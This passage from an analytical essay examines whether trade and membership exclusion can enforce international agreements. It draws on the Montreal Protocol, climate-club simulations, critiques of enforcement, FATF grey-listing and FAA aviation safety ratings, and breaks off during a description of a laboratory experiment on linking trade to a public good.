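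The treaty also contained a threat to ban goods made with the chemicals even if the finished goods contained none, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. The parties were to consider this wider ban, which would have affected a much larger share of an outsider's exports. UNEP records the question as the parties' Decision V/17. The parties never adopted the ban, which experts concluded was impracticable and Barrett thinks was unnecessary.

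He also explains why outsiders could believe the remaining threats. If a party gave up CFCs but kept importing them, production would move abroad, and the party would lose its factories without saving the ozone layer. Banning the imports prevented this, so each party had its own reason to carry out the threat. It also lost little by refusing to buy chemicals it was giving up anyway. In the ten-state example, the 0.2 that each member loses by penalising an outsider would have been close to zero, or even a gain.

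Trade measures were only part of the treaty. Developing countries had looser limits at first but had to reach the same end point as rich ones. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones for the cost of complying. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Such payments lower the threshold for the countries that receive them. If a fund covers 2 of the 5 that a poor state pays to act, that state will join once four others have, instead of six. The donors have to supply the 2, so they need a stronger reason to take part.

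The treaty treats members that break the rules more gently than it treats outsiders. UNEP's *Article 4A* covers a party that has taken all practicable steps but still can't stop producing a chemical by its deadline. That party must stop exporting used, recycled and reclaimed supplies of the chemical, except for destruction, presumably so that it can't sell new production abroad as recycled stock. It also remains subject to the general non-compliance procedure. Barrett argues that a treaty must penalize members as well as outsiders, since otherwise a country could escape the penalty by joining and then ignoring its obligations.

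The parties have since extended the treaty. UNEP's amended *Article 4* applies the import ban to more groups of chemicals. In 2008 Barrett wrote that the treaty could not directly regulate hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but don't harm ozone. The amended treaty, reproduced in NUS Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol* (2019), now lists them as controlled substances.

### How much the trade measures contributed

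Every UN member eventually ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the world had phased out CFCs by 2010. Barrett gives much of the credit to the trade restrictions, which he says the parties never had to impose. However, the amended Article 4 required parties to ban imports from non-parties starting in January 1990, when many countries had not yet joined. He presumably means that no important country stayed outside long enough to suffer much.

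The best statistical evidence comes from *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016), which uses the dates on which countries ratified to estimate how their decisions affected one another. Barrett and Dannenberg report Wagner's finding that early ratifications led other countries to ratify because of the trade restriction. We would expect this if each new member makes it costlier to stay out. But other influences could produce a similar pattern. For instance, CFC substitutes probably became cheaper and easier to buy as more countries switched to them.

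In *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022) found that countries that liberalised trade tended to ratify the Protocol's later amendments faster. This finding is a correlation and concerns trade policy more broadly than the ban in Article 4, so it supports the argument only indirectly.

Sceptics reply that the ozone problem was unusually easy. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to public fear of skin cancer, strong scientific agreement and reasonable substitutes for CFCs. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, it adds that the benefits exceeded the costs for most countries, and that some influential states had good reason to act even alone. In the ten-state example, acting costs such a state less than 1, so it needs no penalty. Barrett accepts much of this, and adds that the companies that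 made CFCs were also best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty opened a new market for them as it closed the old one.

Favourable conditions explain early signing by rich countries better than later signing by others. China and India had large populations that were beginning to buy refrigerators, and CFCs were cheap. Both countries were still outside the Montreal Protocol when the import ban began in 1990. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. The trade ban alone had not brought them in, though it probably made the offer of funding harder to refuse.

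## Three arguments against relying on exclusion

Barrett came to admire the Montreal Protocol only gradually. In 1994, five years after it took effect, he wrote that it might not have left the world much better off than if each country had acted alone. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) quotes that judgment and adds that most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments ratified the treaty. If so, the Protocol's good record may partly reflect how little it required at first.

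### Shallow treaties are easy to keep

By the mid-1990s many scholars had concluded that states keep most of their treaties even though other members rarely punish breaches, and some inferred that penalties hardly matter. Downs and colleagues reply that whether penalties matter depends on a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Members will keep a shallow treaty whether or not anyone punishes violations.

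They compare the mistake to a school official's attempt to find out whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the wrong notes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and finds few in either. But an orchestra with less rehearsal time can play easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to write, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect one another to break.

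A tariff example shows why deeper rules are harder to keep. Two countries each charge a 20 per cent tariff on the other's goods. Each country gains $10 million a year for every percentage point the other cuts. Cutting its own tariff hurts its protected industries, very little for the first point but more for each further one. In this example, the cost in millions of dollars is the square of the number of points cut.

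If both countries cut their tariffs by two points, each gains 20 and loses 4, for a net gain of 16 a year. A country that secretly restores its old tariff avoids the loss of 4 and still gains the 20. If both cut by four points, each has a net gain of 24 a year, but cheating now saves 16. Doubling the cut raises the treaty's value to each country by half but quadruples the gain from cheating.

Suppose a country cheats on a treaty and its partner takes a year to notice, then suspends it. To deter cheating, the suspension must cost the country at least as much as it saved by cheating. The table does not include interest.

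| Points cut by each country | Yearly gain from the treaty ($m) | Saved by a year's cheating ($m) | Shortest suspension that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | About 6 weeks |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 3 months |
| 4 | 24 | 16 | 8 months |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 12 months |

A suspension also costs the country that imposes it, so each government may doubt that the other could keep one up for more than six months. In that case, they will probably sign a treaty that cuts tariffs by three points, since the threat of a suspension of just over five months is enough to deter cheating, and neither will cheat. An observer would see perfect compliance and no punishment, and might wrongly conclude that the two countries could have kept a five-point treaty just as easily.

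In Downs and colleagues' model, both countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts them by 5 per cent needs a punishment lasting two periods. Even a punishment that lasts forever can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent.

Deterrence depends on the violator's gain, which may be larger than the victim's loss. Downs (1998) points out in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that a penalty big enough to compensate the victim may therefore be too small to deter. This is a problem for the World Trade Organization, which limits retaliation to the harm done.

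The best example for the depth argument is the World Trade Organization. Under its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members approved sanctions only once. When governments negotiated much deeper commitments in the Uruguay Round of 1986–94, they removed the veto, so rulings and retaliation now go ahead unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues doubt that governments would have accepted the deeper commitments if the veto had remained. By contrast, the 1979 SALT II treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had no such enforcement procedure, and it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, roughly what both sides already planned.

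This argument doesn't rule out exclusion. Downs and colleagues want more enforcement, including by linking one agreement to another. But their argument implies that states' rare violations of the postal convention are poor evidence that a similar clause would hold together a treaty restricting something governments badly want to do. Downs later found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in a set of environmental agreements, but this is evidence about which treaties contain penalties, not whether the penalties work.

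Opponents answer that a shallow treaty can be a first step. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required members to halve their CFC consumption by 2000, and in 1990 they agreed to phase it out. Calling the Protocol shallow fits its first years much better than its later ones. But treaties don't always deepen. The Mediterranean Plan, an agreement to clean up the sea, won consensus by leaving out any meaningful limits on dumping, and Downs and colleagues report that pollution then increased.

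They also admit that some deep agreements had no provision for enforcement, including the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. They explain that depth would have to be measured against the behaviour of the Soviet system, which no longer exists. This isn't very convincing for a treaty signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Their most important concession is that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They still recommend enforcement because governments know far more about imposing penalties than about changing prices or ideas.

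### Do states obey the law or their interests?

In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), the American law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner argue that international law emerges from states pursuing their own interests, given how power is distributed among them. In their view, a state often does what a rule requires because it has no reason to do otherwise, or because a stronger state forces it to. Two states can also cooperate when each can retaliate against the other. But they doubt that treaties can solve problems that require many states to cooperate, the kind Barrett and Nordhaus designed their penalties for.

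One of Goldsmith and Posner's examples is the protection of fishing boats in wartime. In 1900 the U.S. Supreme Court held that international custom exempted coastal fishing boats from capture. They argued from the historical record that navies had mostly left the boats alone when they weren't worth seizing, and had seized them when there was a military reason to. On this view, the custom described what navies found convenient and did not restrain them.

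If that is true of rules in general, an exclusion clause adds little. A strong state can cut off a weak one without a treaty, and a large group will fail to punish a strong state even if a treaty allows it, because each member will leave the burden to the others.

Some critics agree that states are self-interested but deny that law therefore can't matter to them. A state that breaks a clear promise may lose the trust of governments it will need later, and a treaty can make the promise clear. Supporters of exclusion reply more directly that a penalty changes what is in a state's interest. In the ten-state example, a state that joins to escape six trade penalties is acting from self-interest, but it would have had no such interest without the agreement. This answers the claim that law can't matter to self-interested states, but only members' behaviour can settle whether they will impose the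 penalties.

### Breaches that nobody planned

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, think that enforcement theorists misunderstand what a breach usually is. Abram Chayes had been legal adviser to the U.S. State Department and Antonia Handler Chayes under-secretary of the Air Force, and in their experience governments seldom calculate whether breaking a treaty would benefit them. Officials have too little time to reconsider every commitment, so they follow the rule. Their government also helped negotiate the treaty and probably shaped it to suit its interests, and most officials feel some duty to keep it.

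Chayes and Chayes don't claim to have proved that states generally comply with their international obligations, and they say nobody could. For example, nobody can decide how much Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia should count against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They treat compliance as a useful working assumption and ask why states sometimes fall short.

The rule is often unclear. GATT prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese steelmakers to limit their American sales "voluntarily". Lawyers could argue either way about whether that broke the agreement. A country may also need years to change its industry, and a check made in the meantime will show it in breach.

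Their most persuasive explanation is lack of capacity. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But a government that promises to cut sulphur emissions must change what power companies and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors and money. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully met their duty to report CFC consumption each year. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the figures without technical help. Suspending their trading rights would not have helped them collect the figures.

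Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and regular reporting. If a state still doesn't comply, the other members should question each of its excuses until it must either obey or admit that it is defying the rule. They cite a radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. A 1972 treaty allowed such radars only at the edge of the country, but the Soviet government said this one tracked objects in space. The United States kept the treaty in force, and after years of argument the Soviet government acknowledged the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. But the United States had also tied the issue to progress on future arms agreements, so the Soviet Union risked losing that progress by holding out.

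Critics think penalties are a poor way to enforce agreements because they are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. Usually only major powers can impose them, and they work best against weak countries, which makes them look illegitimate. Penalties may even do harm. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* cites some evidence from contracts between individuals that the threat of outside punishment weakens people's own reasons for keeping a bargain. It suggests that too much coercion could do the same to agreements between states, though a government answers to voters and industries and may not react as an individual would.

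Downs and colleagues reply that many breaches are plainly deliberate. The Washington Naval Treaty limited the size of warships between the world wars, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Europe subsidised its oilseed producers and Japan restricted beef imports, in breach of trade rules, because their farmers wanted this, not because officials misunderstood the rules. Technical advice or a better reporting form would not have prevented these breaches.

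Both sides cite rules on oil tanker pollution as evidence. Tankers used to wash out their tanks at sea, and from 1954 a treaty limited how much oil they could discharge. Few operators obeyed, partly because nobody could watch every ship. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that oil and water never mixed. Almost every owner complied, although the equipment was expensive. Chayes and Chayes say owners complied because inspectors could easily check for the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that MARPOL, the convention containing the new rule, also let ports turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. One day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine.

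Downs and colleagues explain this case better, because inspection would have had little effect on an owner whose ship could sail whatever the inspectors found. But the penalty worked only after governments had written a rule whose violations were visible to inspectors, as Chayes and Chayes would expect.

Chayes and Chayes accept that some governments move only under threat, and they would keep coercion for the worst cases. After years of failed appeals in the International Whaling Commission, Japan joined a temporary halt to whaling after the United States threatened trade sanctions. The remaining disagreement is about how common deliberate breaches are, and the rarity of penalties can't settle it. In the two-country tariff example, the threat of a six-month suspension makes the treaty work, so neither country ever has to impose one.

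### The case against linking trade to other goals

The economist Jagdish Bhagwati, of Columbia University, makes a narrower objection. He has long defended free trade and opposed issue linkage, especially over labour. Issue linkage means using trade benefits to enforce obligations in another field. Many governments of developing countries agree with him.

The economic part of his argument draws on the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen's principle that a government generally needs at least as many policy instruments as it has goals. Suppose a government wants cheap imports for its consumers and safer factories abroad, and can use only a tariff. A tariff of zero keeps imports cheap but puts no pressure on foreign factories. A tariff of 20 per cent may put pressure on them, but it makes imports expensive. A compromise of 10 per cent may be too low to make the factories safer and still high enough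 to hurt consumers. This is consistent with Limão's result that linkage can improve cooperation on one issue at the expense of another.

Bhagwati would give each goal its own institution. The World Trade Organization would deal with trade, and the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency that sets labour standards, would deal with working conditions. When critics complain that the ILO can't punish anyone, he answers that public criticism can shame governments into changing. His view on this point is close to that of Chayes and Chayes.

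He also argues that protectionists take control of the conditions placed on trade access. Domestic firms and unions that fear foreign competition will support standards that poor exporters fail to meet. A clause may therefore cover child labour in Asia but not the treatment of migrant farm workers in the United States. Trade ministers from developing countries pressed this point at the World Trade Organization's 1996 meeting in Singapore. The final declaration rejected the use of labour standards for protectionist purposes and named the ILO as the body responsible for them. In 1999, President Clinton told a Seattle newspaper that he eventually wanted sanctions to back labour standards. This angered many of the delegations that had come to the city to launch new trade talks. Their anger and quarrels over farm subsidies both contributed to the meeting's collapse.

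Opponents of linkage most often cite the example of Bangladesh. In the early 1990s Senator Tom Harkin proposed a ban on American imports of goods made by children. The bill never became law, but Bangladeshi clothing factories, which depended on American buyers, dismissed about 50,000 children, according to UNICEF, the UN children's agency. Follow-up visits found some of them breaking stones, hustling on the street or working as prostitutes. The threat removed children from clothing exports, as its supporters wanted, but left many of them worse off.

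Supporters of linkage reply that the bill offered the children nothing in place of their wages. In 1995 the Bangladeshi manufacturers' association agreed with the ILO and UNICEF to move working children into schools and pay them a stipend. The American threat probably helped persuade the manufacturers to agree, so the case also gives some support to combining pressure with aid, as the Montreal Protocol did.

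Defenders of exclusion also have an answer to Tinbergen's principle. The principle assumes that a government raises the tariff, but a successful threat leaves trade unchanged. Downs notes that there may also be no other instrument for public goods, because members can't withhold the good itself. This reply is strong for ozone but weaker for factory conditions, which mainly affect the exporting country's own workers, so importing countries don't need a penalty to stop free riding.

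The charge of protectionism is harder to answer, because the World Trade Organization already ties trade to other rules that rich countries wanted. Since 1995 its members have had to protect patents and copyrights, and a state that fails to do so can lose trade benefits. Unions ask why trade penalties should protect drug companies' patents but not workers' rights. Bhagwati answers that patents didn't belong in the organisation either, and compares the agreement on them to a scheme for collecting royalties from poor countries.

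## Does losing access cost a state enough to change its conduct?

Bhagwati and his opponents disagree about which rules deserve a trade penalty, but their dispute matters only if losing access to a market changes what governments do. In the ten-state example, a loss of more than 2 was enough, but the example assumed that governments add up their gains and losses and act on the total. No group of states has yet put a tariff on others for staying outside a climate agreement, so economists have had to simulate one. In finance and aviation, countries have faced tighter access, and there is a record of what they did next.

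### Where low tariffs work and where they fail

Nordhaus tested 44 versions of his climate club, combining four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) with eleven tariff rates from zero to 10 per cent. He divided the world into 15 regions. In each version he set the club's carbon price equal to the worldwide harm he assumed a ton of carbon dioxide does. A computer started with some group of members, then picked groups of regions at random and moved them in or out of the club whenever every region in the group would gain. The club was stable once no group could gain by moving.

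Without a tariff, no region joined at any target carbon price. At $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2 or 3 per cent brought in nearly every region. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff secured more than 90 per cent of the possible gains from cooperation. At $100, the club mostly failed. Even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring in every region, and at mid-range tariffs so few regions joined that the global average carbon price was lower than with the $50 target.

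As the carbon price rises, joining becomes expensive much faster than staying out does. In Nordhaus's model, full membership cuts emissions by 18 per cent at a carbon price of $25 a ton and by 72 per cent at $100. The cost of cutting rises roughly with the square of the cut, so joining costs a country about sixteen times as much at $100 as at $25, even after subtracting what it gains from its own cuts. A 4 per cent tariff on its exports, however, hurts it no more at the higher price. These figures illustrate Downs and colleagues' point about depth, that a mild penalty can hold together only a fairly mild treaty.

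Some regions were also much less likely to join than others. Canada joined in 88 per cent of the versions with a tariff, the United States in 70 per cent, China in 63 per cent, India in 53 per cent and South Africa in 45 per cent. Countries that burn a lot of coal for each dollar they produce pay more to cut emissions, and countries that trade little lose less from a tariff. So the penalty is weakest against some of the countries whose emissions matter most.

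Nordhaus found that the results at carbon prices of $50 and $100 a ton changed considerably when he varied the cost of cutting emissions. If clean energy is now cheaper than he assumed, a demanding club would be easier to hold together. He also ran the model with no tariff, starting with the countries that had binding limits under the Kyoto Protocol, and the coalition collapsed every time. This matches what happened to the Protocol, but the model was almost bound to produce that result because no country in it joins without a tariff.

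### What happens when outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) drop that assumption in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* Their model uses 2014 data for 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. Members penalise outsiders with whatever mix of import tariffs and export taxes benefits the members most, which comes to about 17 per cent on a typical product, well above Nordhaus's highest tariff. Outsiders retaliate with the trade taxes that suit them best.

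Farrokhi and Lashkaripour model a club in which a few founders move first and the other countries then decide whether to join. They raise the club's carbon price until some country would rather stay out, and report the highest price at which every country joins. The ideal policy in their model, a carbon price of $156 everywhere, would cut world emissions by 41 per cent.

| Founders | Highest price at which all join (per ton) | Cut in world emissions | Share of the ideal cut |
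|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% | 33% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% | 45% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% | 68% |

The range of 33 to 68 per cent therefore depends on who starts the club. Larger founders buy more of the outsiders' exports, so their penalties can do more harm. When the EU and the United States begin together, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join because they trade heavily with the founders. Each new member adds its own penalties, which brings in countries further away. China joins in the fifth round, and India and Australia in the last. Barrett and Dannenberg showed that retaliation raises the number of members needed before joining is worthwhile, and founders that produce 46 per cent of world output can evidently reach that number.

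The 3.4 per cent figure for border taxes comes from a different simulation, in which no club exists and each government does what is best for itself. Countries' own carbon taxes cut world emissions by 5.4 per cent. Adding the best possible border taxes cuts them by another 1.3 per cent, which is 3.4 per cent of the further 37.6 per cent cut that ideal carbon pricing would achieve. Border taxes do so little partly because the model bases them on national averages, so a foreign factory that cleans up pays the same as before. They also reduce demand for fuel, which lowers its price and leads countries such as Russia and Saudi Arabia to burn more. The EU's actual border charge tries to measure individual producers' emissions, so the first problem may affect it less.

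The main weakness of the club results is that Farrokhi and Lashkaripour choose the founders themselves. They check that founders end up better off than under today's policies, but not that each would still found a club if it could leave that to others. They infer from the environmental taxes that governments collect that the American government values avoiding a ton of emissions at about $7, but a club founded with the EU would require it to charge $53. The two larger results therefore assume that the founders form a club, which the model does not explain.

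The results changed little with different main assumptions, including those about the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide and how easily buyers switch between suppliers. But outsiders in the model can retaliate only through trade taxes on members. A real government could also withhold military cooperation or stop selling minerals that members need.

Both models also assume that governments consider only national income. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods and demanded an end to the prosecution of Brazil's former president Jair Bolsonaro. The Brazilian Supreme Court convicted him that September. The tariff exempted many important exports, judges decided the case, and Trump was not enforcing an international rule. Still, Brazil accepted a tariff far above the highest in Nordhaus's model when the demand concerned its own courts. The models are good evidence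 of how large a loss would be and which countries would feel it, but they can't show that a government would give way.

### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) provides a real test. It is an intergovernmental body in Paris, founded in 1989 to stop the laundering of drug money, and it now also works against the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. Its 40 recommendations are not a treaty, but most countries have committed to following them, as members or through regional bodies modelled on it.

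A team of experts reviews each country about once every ten years. The team first checks the country's laws, then visits to see whether they work, for instance whether banks know who really owns an account. The government can dispute the draft report before the members discuss it. A country with poor results normally gets a year to improve before its name can appear on a public list.

The FATF puts a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list" if the country has agreed to a plan and timetable for fixing them. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and asks all states to check dealings with them more closely. In the most extreme cases, it asks states to restrict financial dealings.

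The FATF's grey list had 22 jurisdictions in June 2026, according to its *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). On 30 October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The remaining 18 include Kenya, Kuwait, Lebanon, Venezuela and Vietnam. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar are on the black list, and the FATF asks for restrictions only against the first two.

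### How banks turn a listing into a cost

Suppose a company in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, buys machinery and must pay in dollars. Its bank probably makes the payment through an account at a larger bank in New York, called a correspondent bank. American rules require the New York bank to consider how well Côte d'Ivoire controls money laundering. A grey-listing counts against the country, but it does not by itself oblige the New York bank to investigate every Ivorian customer.

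Regulators elsewhere give similar advice. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encourages firms to take the grey list into account even though the FATF does not call for extra checks. The European Union goes further: it uses the FATF's lists when drawing up its own list of high-risk countries, and it legally requires European banks to make extra checks on dealings with those countries.

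A New York bank that handles payments for an Ivorian bank may ask more questions, hold payments for longer or charge more. If the Ivorian bank's account earns little, the New York bank may close it. Banks do this to protect themselves from fines and scandal, without any government ordering it, so FATF members mostly can't leave the cost of enforcement to one another. But the FATF also has little control over how large the penalty is or who bears it.

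According to UCLA's summary of *The Bankers' Blacklist*, a book by the political scientist Julia Morse, foreign banks are expected to cut their lending to a listed country, whose own banks then press their government for new laws. This is the ten-state calculation again, except that private lenders impose the penalty and domestic banks pass the pressure on to the government.

### What the lists have cost

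In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found evidence that international banks moved resources away from listed states and that listing significantly increased the number of states that made financing terrorism a crime.

The largest estimate of the cost comes from a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold. They studied 89 emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, using a machine-learning method to choose which other economic influences to hold constant. They estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, which would be $3.8 billion for a country with a $50 billion economy.

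Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a much smaller effect in 2016, using records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. The number of cross-border payments a grey-listed country received fell by up to 10 per cent, while the number it sent did not change. They found little evidence of an effect on trade.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question whether markets punish listed countries at all. They find no statistically significant link between listing and cross-border bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. Their results differ from those of other studies partly because of the method. The usual approach compares a country before and after listing with other countries over the same years. If some of those other countries are already listed,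 they make poor comparisons and can distort the estimate. Case-Ruchala and Nance use newer methods designed to avoid this problem.

A bank may have to consult dozens of official lists, many of which conflict, and it can buy detailed reports on individual clients from specialist firms. It learns little from a country's place on the grey list compared with what it learns from those reports.

The studies could overstate or understate the cost of listing. A government that is losing control of its finances may frighten investors and fail its FATF review at the same time, so a researcher could blame the listing for money that would have left anyway. But the FATF publishes its reviews before it lists anyone, and investors who read them may leave early, so a comparison that starts on the day of listing would miss part of the loss. A finding of no significant link also doesn't prove that the cost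 is zero, because capital flows to small economies vary so much from year to year that a modest loss is hard to detect.

I find a modest cost more plausible than the IMF paper's estimate of a typical loss of 7.6 per cent of GDP. A loss that large should be hard to miss in a range of countries and measures, and Case-Ruchala and Nance didn't find it. Vietnam joined the grey list in June 2023 and reported record foreign investment in 2024, its first full year on the list, though one country proves little and Vietnam had a manufacturing boom to attract investors.

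### What listed countries did

Many governments still respond to grey-listing. The FATF grey-listed Côte d'Ivoire on 25 October 2024. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), the country strengthened its supervision of banks, gave investigators better information about who owns companies, and brought more money-laundering prosecutions. By June 2026 it had largely completed its plan, and inspectors then visited to check that the reforms were working. It left the list two years after it was added.

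Case-Ruchala and Nance attribute such responses to a widely shared belief that listing is expensive, which leads governments to act to avoid it whether or not the expense would ever arrive. In the short run, that belief would help supporters of exclusion, since a feared loss can change conduct as well as a real one. It is a less secure basis for a demanding rule, because a government with much to lose by complying has a reason to check whether the threat is real.

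The Ivorian case can't show how much the penalty contributed, because every country on the grey list has promised reforms and works with the FATF and its regional partners to carry them out. Chayes and Chayes would expect a government to improve under those conditions even if banks ignored the list.

Other governments have moved slowly or not at all. Vietnam has spent more than three years on the grey list, and in October 2026 the FATF expressed significant concern about its progress and gave it until February 2027 to make tangible improvements. Iran is on the black list and has also faced much heavier financial penalties from the United States. The FATF was still calling on it to criminalize terrorist financing in line with FATF standards, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). Iran supports armed groups abroad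 that other governments regard as terrorists, so the demand affects a central part of its foreign policy.

Passing a law is also easier than making it work. In The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, the FATF's president, Giles Thomson, says that 84 per cent of the results its assessors examined in the world's least developed countries showed low effectiveness. Morse's findings on new criminal laws are therefore stronger evidence that listing changes legislation than that it reduces money laundering.

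### Airlines and American safety ratings

Aviation shows more clearly what a country stands to lose. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. It rates the government's aviation authority, so even a careful airline can be penalized for its regulator's failings. Airlines from a country that fails may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones. American airlines also have to stop selling seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

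The FAA downgraded India's aviation safety rating in January 2014. India hired more flight inspectors and regained its top rating in April 2015. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021, as Americans were starting to travel again after the pandemic, and its airlines could not add US routes while their American competitors did. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained the rating in September 2023.

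Thailand took far longer. The FAA downgraded it in December 2015 and restored its rating only in April 2025. Thai Airways had ended its last American route about five weeks before the downgrade, so Thailand had almost no flights to lose. Also in 2015, ICAO publicly warned about Thailand's safety oversight, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Those markets mattered to Thailand, and by October 2017 it had done enough for ICAO to withdraw the warning.

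The comparison suggests that a government moves faster when it has more to lose, but the Philippines doesn't fit. Philippine Airlines depended on its American routes, and the downgrade stopped it from expanding them, yet the country took from January 2008 to April 2014 to regain its rating. Its regulator had to find qualified inspectors and rebuild its licensing system, which takes time however much money is at stake. All four governments also had their own reasons to want safe airlines. These cases therefore test whether losing access can speed up a reform that a government already accepts, which is easier than getting it to accept a rule it opposes.

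### Evidence from treaties in general

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (*PNAS*, 2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, while those on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not.

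Hoffman and colleagues then looked at features that governments could change when they write a treaty, and found that only enforcement arrangements showed the potential to make treaties outside trade and finance more effective. Supporters of exclusion can reasonably cite this, particularly against the view that reporting and discussion are enough. But the team also concluded that successful treaties worked more through shared norms and social pressure than through slow legal change, which is closer to Chayes and Chayes's account.

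The finding about enforcement comes from comparing treaties, and governments did not assign enforcement clauses at random. They may agree to penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, in which case those treaties would have done well without them. They may also save penalties for the hardest problems, which would make enforcement look weaker than it is. The survey can't separate these effects, so it describes enforcement only as having potential.

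Enforcement can also include measures other than exclusion, such as a court awarding damages or a council suspending a member's vote, so the result doesn't show how much losing trade or membership adds. The success of trade treaties isn't direct evidence either, because members can deny market access to a single country but can't do the same with a public good such as the ozone layer.

### Evidence that could settle the question

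The FATF's rules allow a better test than most. In the round of reviews that began in 2013, a country was normally considered for listing if it did badly on 20 or more of the 40 recommendations, though other failings could lead to this too. Countries that did badly on 19 were probably much like those that did badly on 20. If the second group later lost more foreign lending and passed more laws, the listing process would be the likely reason. There are few such countries, so researchers would need bank records of individual payments and closed accounts instead of national totals. They would also need to track prosecutions and seized assets, not just new laws.

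Researchers could study the aviation ratings similarly by recording how many flights to the United States each country's airlines had when the FAA began its assessment, and how long the government took to fix the faults. They would have to include countries that reformed after a private FAA warning and before any downgrade, because leaving them out would omit the threats that worked best. If governments with many flights at stake fixed the faults no faster than those with few, after allowing for the money and inspectors each had, then the size of the loss would matter less than Barrett and Nordhaus suppose.

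## Will members exclude a rule-breaker, even a powerful one?

The United States gave up very little when it stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Tariffs usually cost the country that imposes them more than that, and the target can respond with tariffs of its own. A government may therefore accept a rule that calls for penalties but hesitate to impose one, particularly on a country it depends on.

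### A laboratory test of linking

Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether people would tie trade to a public good when the attempt could leave everyone worse off. They recruited 600 undergraduates at two German universities and put them in groups of five that stayed together for 25 rounds. In each round, every student handed in a red or a black card without knowing what the others would choose. A black card earned 5 tokens for the student who played it, while a red card earned 2 tokens for everyone in the group, including the student who played it. A student therefore always earned 3 tokens more by playing black, but each student earned 10 tokens if all five played red and only 5 if all five played black.

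The students also earned tokens from something that worked like trade, though the instructions never called it that. In the ordinary game, they received this income whatever colour they played. In the linked game, a student earned it only from group members who had played the same colour, so red and black players in effect stopped trading with each other.

Trade with each partner was worth 3 tokens in half of the main groups and 1 token in the other half. When it was worth 3, a student in the linked game did better by playing red if at least three of the other four played red. When it was worth 1, red was better only if all four did.

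Each group played five rounds of the ordinary game and then voted four times, each time choosing the game for the next five rounds. In some groups, a single vote put everyone into the linked game, and all players could then choose either colour. Other groups needed three votes when trade was worth 3 tokens and four when it was worth 1. In these groups, students who had voted for the link then had to play red for all five rounds. The first rule resembles a government imposing tariffs on its own, and the second resembles a treaty that needs a minimum number of ratifications.

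| Value of trade per partner | Votes needed for the link | Groups that chose it at the first vote | Groups that chose it at the last vote | Red cards in linked groups after the last vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 1 | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 3 tokens | 3, and voters are bound | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| 1 token | 1 | 100% | 75% | 72% |
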